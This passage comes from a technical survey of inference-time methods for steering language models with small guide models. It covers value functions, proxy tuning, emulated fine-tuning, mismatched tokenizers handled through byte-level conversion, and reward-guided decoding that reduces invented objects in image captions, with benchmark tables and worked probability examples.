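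Best-of-N is a strong baseline, so the value function clearly remained useful. But the comparison doesn't show how much performance was lost in the transfer, because measuring that would require a second value function trained on the larger model's completions. The length experiment is also an easy test, because the goal is simple and the reward has no noise.

In another experiment, Mudgal and colleagues applied the value function to a version of PaLM 2-XXS trained with DPO, which changes how a model completes its responses. Choosing among eight blocks at a time with the DPO model gave about the same tradeoff between quality and KL divergence as choosing among 32 with the original model. With four candidates, however, the value function did no better on the DPO model than ordinary best-of-four.

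Xu and colleagues tested a larger jump in size. They built GenARM's guide from the 7-billion-parameter (7B) Tulu 2 model and used it to steer the 7B, 13B and 70B versions, which had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. Each size also had a DPO version for comparison.

The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges each answer against a reference answer, here from the unguided 7B model. The main measure is a win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. GenARM beat DPO at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B, and at 70B closed more than 70% of the gap between the base model and the DPO model.

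The last figure depends on which answers the model is compared against. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the reference, the same guide recovered just over 60% of the gap in the length-controlled win rate and about 50% in the uncorrected one. The guide also became less competitive with DPO as the base model grew. A mismatch between guide and base model could explain this, but so could the fact that DPO trains 70 billion parameters on the preference data while the guide has only seven billion. Separating the two explanations would require a 70B guide for the 70B model, but the point of a small guide is to avoid training a model that large.

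Guidance strength was harder to transfer between set-ups. With the Tulu models, Xu and colleagues had to lower the weight w in ARGS from 1.5 to 0.4 to avoid gibberish. They had also changed the reward model and were generating longer answers, so the change of base model may not be the reason.

*LLMdoctor* (2026) repeats this test with a newer method and a different guide. It reports that the 7B guide beat DPO at all three Tulu 2 sizes, with a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% at 70B compared with 82.0% for DPO. That gap is too small to establish a lead on 805 prompts, but matching DPO at 70B is better than GenARM's result. The test covers only the same model family and benchmark.

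### Copying the effect of fine-tuning

Developers often release a small model in two versions, one before and one after fine-tuning. The difference between the two can serve as a guide. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. It starts from the observation that any fine-tuned model solves the RLHF problem for some reward, namely

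r(x, y) = log(tuned(y | x) / untuned(y | x))

with β = 1. This is the ratio that TreeBoN uses to score partial responses. Emulated fine-tuning takes the ratio from a small pair of models and applies it to a large untuned one:

new probability of v ∝ large(v | prefix) · tuned(v | prefix) / untuned(v | prefix)

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model gives high probabilities to his year of birth and to two cities. Fine-tuning has taught the small model to answer with a place, but not which city is right. The large model favours the right city but may still answer with the year. With made-up probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

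| Next word | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Large, untuned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1955" | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| "Boston" | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The ratio removes the year, and the large model's probabilities determine the choice between the cities. Like GenARM, the method rescales the probabilities at every token. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as an approximation to a sum over whole responses that nobody can compute.

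Mitchell and colleagues tested applying a small pair's ratio to a large base model within three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon, on 256 prompts from each of two datasets. GPT-4 judged the answers on a scale where 0 was the small tuned model's score and 1 was the large tuned model's. On average, the emulated model achieved nearly 70% of the possible improvement in factual accuracy, but less of the improvement in helpfulness. When they instead applied a large pair's ratio to a small base model, helpfulness improved more than accuracy. This suggests that a small pair can make a large model answer questions, but that some of what makes a large tuned model helpful comes from tuning it at full size.

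The method needs three forward passes per token, one through the large model and two through small ones. With Llama 2 70B, it generated 6.1 tokens per second on one dataset, compared with 9.3 for a tuned 70B model running alone. The small tuned model can draft tokens for the combined models to check, as in speculative sampling. This raised the speed to 15.1 tokens per second, although drafting could speed up the tuned 70B model too.

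### Proxy tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same formula. They write it in terms of logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, so the ratio becomes a difference:

new score of v = large(v) + tuned(v) − untuned(v)

The two small models don't have to belong to the large model's family, but all three must share a vocabulary. In the main experiments, the small models were Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and the large models were the untuned 13B and 70B versions. Meta had also released chat versions at those sizes, so the researchers could measure how much of the gap between untuned and tuned models the method closed. On average, it closed 91% at 13B and 88% at 70B.

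The average covers five tests with very different results, which the table shows for the 70B model. Higher is better on every test except the toxic text one. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Arithmetic word problems (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
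| Toxic text (% of outputs) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| Misleading questions, open answers (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The 88% makes the method look better than it is, because the untuned model rarely answers an instruction at all and so sets a very low starting point. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model on its own closes about 76% of the gap. Proxy tuning improves on the small model by 3 to 9 percentage points in every test with room for improvement, but an operator has to run a 70B model and two 7B models to get that improvement.

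On arithmetic, proxy tuning closed 77% of the gap at 13B but only 53% at 70B, because the large chat model had gained much more from tuning than the small guide had. The results for programming were worse. With a 7B model tuned for Python as the guide, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 70.7% of the problems in one benchmark within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the 7B model alone and 89.2% for a 70B model tuned for Python. On a second benchmark, the 7B model alone did better than the proxy-tuned 70B model. Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialised.

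When asked misleading questions with open-ended answers, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned chat model. Direct tuning can make a model lose some of what it learned in pretraining, and proxy tuning may avoid this because it leaves the weights unchanged.

These percentages can't be compared with the 70% for GenARM. Xu and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions and measured the further gain from preference training, which is a smaller and subtler change.

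### Models from another family

The same researchers also tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5, using Llama 2 7B and a version trained on recent news articles. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they limited the test to multiple-choice questions about current events. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the trained 7B model got only 37.2% right alone. A weaker model from another family therefore supplied some useful information. But each answer was a single letter, and the training articles came from searches for those same questions, so the result provides little evidence about steering a long answer.

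*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between a change of model size and a change of model family. Its method, integrated value guidance, adjusts the probability of each token using the ratio of a tuned model's token probabilities to an untuned model's, which the paper calls an implicit value function. It then uses a separately trained value function, called explicit, to choose between blocks of 30 tokens. The method keeps two partial responses, extends each in two ways, and keeps the best two of the four.

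They tried two sets of guides. For the Tulu set, the token guide was the Tulu 2 7B pair, and the value function came from a Llama 3 reward model. For the Llama set, they built both guides from Llama 2 7B. The base models were two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and two models from Mistral, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. All four use Llama 2's tokenizer, so vocabulary differences do not affect the comparison. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

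| Base model | Guides | Unguided | Tokens only | Blocks only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Tulu | 10.0 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama | 10.0 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Tulu | 16.9 | 16.1 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Llama | 16.9 | 17.9 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu | 19.5 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama | 19.5 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
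| Mixtral 8x7B | Tulu | 25.6 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama | 25.6 | 25.1 | 31.6 | 30.0 |

Choosing between blocks helped in all eight cases, so a change of model family evidently didn't stop the guidance from working. The gains were 6 to 8 points for the Mistral models and 2 to 4 for the Llama models. Meta had already used RLHF on the Llama 2 chat models, which may have left less to improve, so the larger gains don't mean that the guides suited the Mistral models better.

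The token guide did little by itself on any model. Adding it to block selection improved the result in all four Llama cases, by 1.4 to 2.7 points, but worsened it in three of the four Mistral cases. With 805 prompts, differences of about a point could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent with token-level guidance depending more on the model family than block selection does.

Liu and colleagues also used the trained value function to adjust single tokens, as in Controlled Decoding, and scored the answers with a separate reward model, UltraRM. On the Llama 2 models, the scores hardly changed. On Mistral 7B, they fell from 2.05 to −8.01 with the Tulu set and to −0.85 with the Llama set. Mixtral's score fell from 1.89 to −3.58 with the Tulu set but only to 1.74 with the Llama set. The same value functions had improved these models when used to choose between blocks.

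The paper doesn't explain the collapse. One possible cause is the guidance strength, which the researchers tuned on Llama 2 7B Chat and kept for every model. The difference between token guidance and block selection also makes sense in theory. In block selection, the base model writes every candidate on its own, so a poor guide can at worst choose the wrong one. A guide that changes token probabilities can push the base model into text it would hardly ever write, and the guide's scores for such text may be unreliable.

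Search over sampled text has also helped much stronger models. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scored candidates with the ratio between Zephyr 7B, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, and its untuned counterpart. This raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models' own win rates were only about 10%. The ratio can therefore help models outside its own family, but it seems to work better for comparing stretches of text than for adjusting single tokens. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) builds on this approach by using the ratio between two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to guide a tree search with larger models from several families.

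The ratio's quality depends on the tuned model. *Merge and Guide* (2025) finds that trained value functions often give better results than ratios. In one case, the researchers had to stop training a model for humour early because it kept drifting too far from its starting point, and the ratio based on it was noisy. Dividing by the untuned model removes what the two models have in common but leaves the errors from tuning. Berdoz and colleagues had a related problem when they used the ratio alone to pick tokens. If the untuned model gives a token almost no probability, a tiny increase from tuning produces a huge ratio. They therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the tuned model.

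### Guides that adapt to a new model

One way to adapt a value function to a new base model is to supply examples of that model's completions. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes a value function that takes other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards, as additional input. These examples provide information about the reward and the model's current behaviour, and they made the predictions much more accurate. The method is meant to improve reinforcement learning, where a model writes many responses to each prompt anyway. During ordinary use, the base model would have to write the examples first, which would take almost as much compute as best-of-N.

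*V₀* (2026) applies a similar idea before the response begins. Its value model learns from records of how often many different models, including about 247 training stages of each architecture, solved particular problems. Its tests include models that were not in the training data. An operator can use the predictions to choose a model for each problem, but they cover only the prompt, so they can't steer the choice of tokens.

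Other guides write text for the base model to read instead of using token probabilities. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trained small models to give larger ones advice. Advisors trained with GPT-4o mini also helped Qwen2.5-72B, from another developer, on a translation task. But advisors generally helped most when paired with the model they had trained with, so written advice is also somewhat model-specific.

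*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports a similar transfer in mathematics. Its 7B guide suggests concepts that might help solve a problem, and these are added to the base model's prompt. The researchers used the guide with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another family, on hard problems with 128 attempts at each. Llama solved 26.2% of them without suggestions, 28.9% with concepts it had generated itself and 34.3% with the guide's. Some of the benefit may come from varying the prompt, since in a separate test even concepts meant for other problems helped slightly.

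## What if the two models split text into different tokens?

GenARM, proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning multiply or add two models' scores for each token, so both models need the same vocabulary. If the vocabularies differ, an operator can use a guide model that scores plain text, or find a way to convert the guide's token scores into scores for the base model's tokens.

### One word, two splits

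Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, illustrate the problem with the word "unhappiness". In the table, the base model and the guide split it differently. (The paper prints the guide's first token as "unhappy", which would misspell the word.)

| Model | First token | Second token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | "un" (letters 1–2) | "happiness" (letters 3–11) |
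| Guide | "unhappi" (letters 1–7) | "ness" (letters 8–11) |

Adding the scores position by position would combine the base model's score for "un" with the guide's score for "unhappi". At the second position, it would combine the base model's score for what follows "un" with the guide's score for what follows "unhappi", which the base model has not written yet. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls these two problems vocabulary mismatch, where the models choose from different lists of tokens, and segmentation mismatch, where their tokens end at different places in the text.

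Matching tokens by spelling doesn't solve either problem. The guide may also have a token "un" but give it a low score even when it gives a high score to "unhappiness", because its tokenizer never splits that word after "un".

Letting the guide read the base model's text after every token helps only partly, because language models learn from one standard split of each text. Qwen2.5's vocabulary, for example, has a token for "The" but also tokens for "T" and "he". *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) points out that models give the two splits different probabilities even though the text is the same.

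The effect can be large. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, gave the small model OLMo2-1B the unfinished text "Hello wor". The model assigned "ld" a probability of only 0.0005 as the next token, because " world" was always a single token in its training data. After "Hello" alone, it assigned " world" a probability of 0.03, 60 times as high, although the shorter text contains less information about the next word. A guide has the same difficulty whenever the base model stops in the middle of one of the guide's tokens.

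Models in the same family do not always share a tokenizer. Wang and colleagues measured how closely pairs of tokenizers agree on where tokens begin and end, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Qwen3-32B and the newer Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.92. GLM-Z1-9B, from another developer, scored 0.87 with the same Qwen3.5 model, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.81.

### Guides that score plain text

An ordinary reward model avoids the problem because it scores the whole text. The software can turn the base model's tokens into text and split it again with the reward model's tokenizer, without matching individual tokens.

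Splitting text takes little time compared with running a model, but a changed split can force the reward model to recompute part of its KV cache, which takes longer. Suppose the reward model has processed "un" and stored its keys and values, and the base model then writes "happiness". The reward model's tokenizer now splits the full word into "unhappi" and "ness", so the reward model can't reuse the stored keys and values for "un" and has to process the word again.

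New text can change only the last few tokens. Hayase and colleagues prove this for byte-pair encoding, the method behind most tokenizers, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging common neighbouring pieces of text. The software can so keep most of the cache and recompute only the end. If it reprocesses the whole response instead, it loses RAD's computational saving from caching.

This matters more when the guide scores the text more often. Best-of-N scores each response once, so it has no cache to repair. Blockwise search repairs the cache once per block, and ARGS with ten candidates may repair it ten times per token. ARGS also scores many texts that stop mid-word, where the reward model may receive an unfamiliar split. Ending each block after a complete word reduces this risk in English, but not in Chinese or Japanese, where one token can span several words.

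Methods that need the reward model's gradient, such as GGRO, can't simply pass text between the models. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a workaround for diffusion models that zeroes the reward model's input for tokens the two vocabularies don't share.

### Re-encoding the guide's top tokens

*Token-level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TITA, which applies GenARM's sampling rule to models that answer questions about images. When the tokenizers differ, the software converts the guide's k most probable next tokens to text. It then splits each piece of text with the base model's tokenizer and assigns the guide's probability to the result. These converted probabilities replace the guide's own in GenARM's rule.

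This works well when each piece of text is also a single token for the base model. But suppose the guide gives "unhappy" a probability of 0.35 and the base model's tokenizer splits the word into "un" and "happy". TITA's pseudocode does not specify how to handle this case. Assigning 0.35 to "un" makes sense, because the base model would have to write "un" next. Assigning 0.35 to both tokens would also encourage the base model to write "happy" immediately, which means the opposite of "unhappy".

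If the guide also gives "unwell" a probability of 0.25, "un" should receive the sum, 0.60, not just the last value assigned. The conversion also needs a rule for base-model tokens that match none of the guide's top k tokens. Because the method multiplies probabilities, a converted probability of zero would rule those tokens out completely.

Chen and colleagues tried k = 5, 10, 20 and 50, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of visual question answering, varied by only 0.3 points in either direction. This suggests that the guide's less likely tokens have little effect. The conversion could still be inaccurate, because an error in splitting the guide's most likely token would occur at every value of k.

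The conversion also does not solve the segmentation problem. Once the base model has written "un", the guide has to continue from "un", even though the word was a single token in its training data. Chen and colleagues consider the mapping stable because the most likely word pieces overlap between vocabularies, but they still recommend a guide from the base model's own family. TITA reduced false statements about images on base models from several families, but its test on text-only models did not test the conversion, because the Llama 3.2 guide and Llama 3.1 base models share a tokenizer.

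### Combining the models byte by byte

Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for each English letter and usually three for a Chinese character. All models have bytes in common, so two models can always combine their predictions for the next byte, even if they share no tokens longer than a byte.

Hayase and colleagues developed ByteSampler to calculate a model's next-byte probabilities from its token probabilities. It finds every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, including sequences whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group.

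Suppose the next word is "sad", "unhappy" or "unwell", and the guide has a token for each, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its probability for "u" as the first byte is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. After "un", its probability for "h" is 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, and its probability for "w" is 0.42. The guide can produce these numbers without processing "un" as a separate token, so it avoids the unfamiliar split.

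The base model writes "sad" with probability 0.6 and "un" with probability 0.4, and follows "un" with "happy" or "well" equally often. GenARM's rule at β = 1 gives "s" and "u" the same product, 0.24, so each has a combined probability of 0.50. After "un", "h" gets 0.58 and "w" gets 0.42. The table compares these probabilities with what the rule would give if both models had a token for each complete word.

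| Word | Base model | Guide | Combined byte by byte | Combined word by word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sad" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "unhappy" | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| "unwell" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The results differ because the byte version rescales the probabilities after every byte. If each word is a complete response, the last column is exactly the target distribution. GenARM misses the target because it also rescales at every step, and working with bytes can introduce the same error inside a word. Guidance strength tuned for tokens may therefore need adjusting for bytes.

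If the software always takes the most probable option, the choice of unit can change what even a single model writes. In the example, the guide's most probable token is "sad", but its most probable first byte is "u". *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) includes a similar case, in which two models assign the same probability to every text but still write different texts. Random sampling doesn't have this problem.

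Calculating byte probabilities takes little extra computation because only the last few bytes can belong to more than one valid token sequence. In one test, processing the text normally took 23.5 tokens of computation on average, and ByteSampler took 24.2. Considering every possible split would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰. But a model that writes byte by byte needs the extra 0.72 tokens at every byte. An English token has about four bytes, so this adds roughly three tokens of computation for each ordinary token, and the software makes four choices instead of one.

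A larger shared unit would save some of these steps. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) suggests using all tokens that appear in every model's vocabulary, but uses bytes in its experiments because they are easier to implement.

Anchored Decoding used ByteSampler for five of the six model pairs it tested. For the sixth, the researchers had trained the guide, TinyComma, with Llama 3.1's tokenizer so that it could work with that model family directly. This avoids conversion but required training a new model on 169.5 billion tokens.

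The byte version worked across model families. With Qwen2.5-72B as the base model and TinyComma as the guide, web searches supported 48% of the factual claims in the generated biographies, compared with 9% for TinyComma alone. At that setting, the method closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. The pair with a shared tokenizer had 53% of its claims supported, but it used a different base model, so the five-point difference does not measure the effect of mismatched tokenizers. The byte version also took much longer to produce its first byte.

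TinyComma limits copying and doesn't represent human preferences. Proxy tuning is closer to alignment, and Hayase and colleagues also used ByteSampler to apply it to models with different tokenizers. In principle, GenARM could work the same way.

### Two methods from training

The same mismatch occurs in distillation, where a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the next-token probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Wang and colleagues' method, byte-prefix marginalisation, converts the teacher's probabilities into probabilities for the student's tokens.

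The software assigns each teacher token to the longest student token that matches its beginning, then adds up the probabilities assigned to each student token. If the teacher gives "unhappy" a probability of 0.35 and "unwell" 0.25, and "un" is the longest match for both, "un" receives 0.60. The probability of teacher tokens with no match goes into a separate category, so the total remains one. This supplies the rule missing from TITA's pseudocode. The software can compute the assignments once for each pair of tokenizers.

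The method also works when the student is partway through a teacher token. Once the student has written "un", the software keeps only the teacher tokens that begin with "un" and rescales their probabilities, without running the teacher again. This gives "happy" a probability of 0.58 and "well" 0.42.

A harder case arises when one student token covers several teacher tokens. In the pairs Wang and colleagues studied, the marker that ends the model's reasoning was one token for the student but could be three for the teacher. No single teacher token begins with the whole marker, so the simple rule would give it a probability near zero and teach the student never to stop reasoning. The correction multiplies the teacher's probabilities for the three pieces. If each is 0.9, the marker's probability is about 0.73. Such cases and positions the method has to skip together made up less than 1% of the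 training data.

With a two-billion-parameter student and three different teachers, the method closed 34 to 44% of the gap between student and teacher on mathematics and programming tests. The strongest competing methods closed 20 to 27%. But an early version reduced the share of the student's programs that passed their tests from 49% to 9%. Tokenizers group spaces differently, so at the start of an indented line the converted probabilities partly reflected how the teacher's tokenizer grouped spaces rather than the indentation the teacher predicted. Ignoring the teacher at tokens made up only of spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of the usable positions in code, prevented the drop, while ignoring the same number of random positions did not.

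Gorbett and Shirazi train a model to write responses to which a second model, the verifier, assigns high probability. Their method, character-level alignment, divides the verifier's score among the first model's tokens after the text is complete. Suppose the first model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the verifier splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", with log probabilities of −7 and −1. The token "un" covers two of the seven letters in "unhappi", so it receives −2. The token "happiness" receives the remaining −5 plus the −1 for "ness", or −6. The two scores add up to −8, the verifier's score for the whole word.

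A verifier from another family worked well even though it split text into different tokens. In one experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters beat its untrained version in 70% of comparisons when a Gemma model was the verifier, and in 63% when it was its own verifier. The Gemma model was larger, which may explain the difference.

### Could these methods guide generation?

No published work appears to have used byte-prefix marginalisation or character-level alignment to guide a frozen model. The closest generation-time methods are GaC, EVA and UNITE, which Wang and colleagues cite as ways to convert several models' predictions to a shared vocabulary. These methods combine models into an ensemble and do not use a reward.

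Byte-prefix marginalisation looks suitable for guidance. In the example with "sad", "unhappy" and "unwell", it gives the same result as combining the models byte by byte, but chooses "un" in one step instead of two. Tokens that cover several guide tokens would be the difficult part. During training, the response already exists, so one pass through the teacher provides all the probabilities for the correction. During generation, the guide would have to process each such candidate before the software could score it. Indentation would also need care, and the operator could switch the guide off there, as Wang and colleagues did in training.

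Character-level alignment is a poor fit because it makes a token's score depend on the text after it. With the guide's probabilities from the example, "un" would get 2/7 of the log probability of "unhappy", or a probability of 0.74. If the word were "unwell", it would get 2/6 of that word's log probability, or a probability of 0.63. The correct value is 0.60 in both cases, and the software must compute it before the rest of the word is generated.

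The two models' tokens don't need to be aligned to compare finished responses. The verifier can split each response with its own tokenizer and compute an average log probability. Gorbett and Shirazi cite earlier work that used this score to select responses at generation time.

### A Llama guide and a Qwen guide for the same translator

In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used two guides with the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which translated 500 texts from Chinese to English or from English to Russian. Both guides came from three-billion-parameter models, one from the base model's own family, Qwen2.5, and the other from Llama 3.2.

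Feng and colleagues trained both guides with DPO on the same pairs of tokens. To create the pairs, a separate translation model, TowerInstruct-7B, generated its two most probable next tokens at each point and completed the translation three times from each. An automatic quality measure then determined which token led to better translations on average. The trained guides score each token with the same log ratio as TreeBoN. During translation, the software converts the rewards of the top candidates into probabilities and adds them, with a weight, to the base model's probabilities.

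For English-to-Russian translation, the Llama guide raised the score on XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 17.5% over ordinary greedy decoding, and the Qwen guide raised it by 17.9%. The Qwen guide also did slightly better on the other language pair and the other two quality measures.

The Llama guide's gain shows that a guide from another family can still help a lot. The Qwen guide's small lead is weak evidence that a shared vocabulary matters, because the Qwen guide was also better at judging next tokens. When Feng and colleagues tested the guides without the base model, the Qwen guide identified the better of two next tokens in 66.0% of cases and the Llama guide in 57.8%. They attribute the difference in translation quality to this difference in accuracy. The Llama guide was better at choosing among eight complete translations by TowerInstruct, so neither guide is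 better in general.

The mismatch may also have been mild; the comparison does not include how often the two tokenizers split the translations differently. Testing the same guides with a Llama translator would help. If each guide did better with its own family, differences in overall skill could not explain the result, but similarities in training data still could. A cleaner test would run a guide and a base model that share a tokenizer both directly and through re-encoding or byte-level fusion, so that any loss in quality came from the conversion alone.

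## Can visual reward models choose between captions from unfamiliar models?

A vision-language model can describe a picture fluently and still mention things that are not in it. A reward model that guides decoding can catch such errors only if it also receives the picture as input. Visual reward models that compare whole sentences have worked on new base models without retraining. The clearest evidence is a pair of reward models that reduced invented objects on three base models, although the two newer models improved less than the oldest.

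### What an image changes

*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small connector network converts these into the kind of vectors that represent text tokens. A language model reads them along with the question and writes its answer one token at a time, so the guidance methods for text still apply.

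The guide also has to process the image. PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model from Google that some of these guides build on, divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid and turns each square into a token. The resulting 256 tokens are about twice as many as in a detailed caption. If a search tries 30 versions of each sentence in a five-sentence caption, the guide has to score 150 partial captions. Reprocessing the image every time would mean processing 38,400 image tokens per caption. A guide that processes tokens from left to right can store the image's keys and values instead, as RAD does with the prefix.

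The goal is often different as well. Most of the text experiments aimed at helpful or harmless answers, while much of the work on images tries to reduce hallucinations, such as a boat in a caption when the photo shows none. Hallucinations are hard to judge. On *VL-RewardBench* (2024), a set of difficult test cases, vision-language models judging other models' responses had error rates above 67% on whether an object was present or what it was, compared with 41.8% on reasoning tasks. Training a seven-billion-parameter model to judge raised its accuracy by 14.7%, so a guide for reducing hallucinations probably needs its own training.

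### Counting invented objects

The standard measure of object hallucination is CHAIR, which dates from 2018. Software lists the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with the objects that people have labelled in the image. CHAIR has two versions, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR_i = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an invented object / all captions

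Suppose a photo shows a dog, a bench, a bicycle and a car, and the caption mentions a dog, a bench and a cat. One of the three objects it mentions is invented, so CHAIR_i is 33%. A caption that mentions only the dog scores a perfect 0%, although it leaves out the other three objects. Researchers therefore also measure recall, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions. Recall is 50% for the first caption and 25% for the second.

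CHAIR_s depends heavily on caption length. If each object has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with two objects has about a 10% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with ten has about a 40% chance.

Neither version checks colours, numbers or positions, so a caption can get all of these wrong and still score 0%. Most tests use photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The standard version of CHAIR recognises only the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, so it misses invented objects of any other kind.

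### Two rewards for one caption

Avoiding invented objects partly conflicts with mentioning all the real ones. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a separate reward for each goal. Its method, MRGD, uses both to choose between candidate sentences.

The hallucination reward comes from PaliGemma with an added layer that outputs a single score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same image, where the preferred response has no hallucinations. The loss for each pair is

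loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + (r(y⁺) − 1)² + r(y⁻)²

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The other two pull the preferred response's score towards 1 and the rejected one's towards 0. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.40, 0.01 and 0.04. The last two terms fix the scale of the scores, which matters because the software later adds this reward to another one.

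Training took about nine minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The model picked the better response in 82% of held-out pairs from the four datasets it was trained on, but in only 68% of 5,000 pairs from another dataset.

The recall reward needs no training. An object detector, OWLv2, lists the objects in the image, and a language tool picks out the objects named in the caption. Another model turns both lists into vectors. A word from the caption counts as a match if its similarity to a detected object is above 0.5, and the reward is

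recall reward = matching words in the caption / objects detected in the image

This estimate is rough because the detector found 56% of the objects in COCO images, and 63% of its detections were correct. The formula also counts matching words instead of objects, so a caption that mentions a "dog" and a "puppy" could earn credit twice for one animal.

MRGD combines the two rewards with a weight w between 0 and 1:

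score = w · hallucination reward + (1 − w) · recall reward

The base model writes k versions of the next sentence, and the guides score the caption up to the end of each. The software keeps the version with the highest score and repeats the process until the caption ends. Waiting for the end of a sentence avoids low scores caused only by cut-off words. The base model's probabilities affect which sentences it writes but do not enter the score, so the weight w sets the balance between the rewards, while k sets the extent of the search.

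Mañas and colleagues illustrate the first step with a photo of boats. The table shows three candidate opening sentences at w = 0.5.

| Content of the sentence | Hallucination reward | Recall reward | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lake or bay with several boats | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| A golf course with boats at the docks | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| A green park beside two lakes | −0.17 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

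The first sentence scores highest. Both rewards have the same weight, but the hallucination reward determines the result because it differs by 1.31 between the candidates, while the recall reward differs by only 0.07.

### The same guides on three base models

Mañas and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. They then applied the same reward models, without retraining, to Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and the small SmolVLM-2. The table shows percentages for COCO images with 30 candidates per sentence.

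| Base model | Setting | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Unguided | 15.05 | 48.94 | 81.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | w = 1 | 4.53 | 18.19 | 76.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | w = 0.5 | 5.34 | 22.54 | 78.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | w = 0 | 24.20 | 73.42 | 85.23 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Unguided | 5.82 | 20.52 | 71.45 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | w = 1 | 4.38 | 15.50 | 69.54 |
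| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | w = 0.5 | 4.76 | 16.75 | 71.47 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | w = 0 | 6.89 | 24.50 | 74.13 |
| SmolVLM-2 2.2B | Unguided | 6.06 | 20.08 | 70.17 |
| SmolVLM-2 2.2B | w = 1 | 4.32 | 14.38 | 68.04 |
| SmolVLM-2 2.2B | w = 0.5 | 4.98 | 16.46 | 69.93 |
| SmolVLM-2 2.2B | w = 0 | 7.09 | 25.00 | 73.22 |

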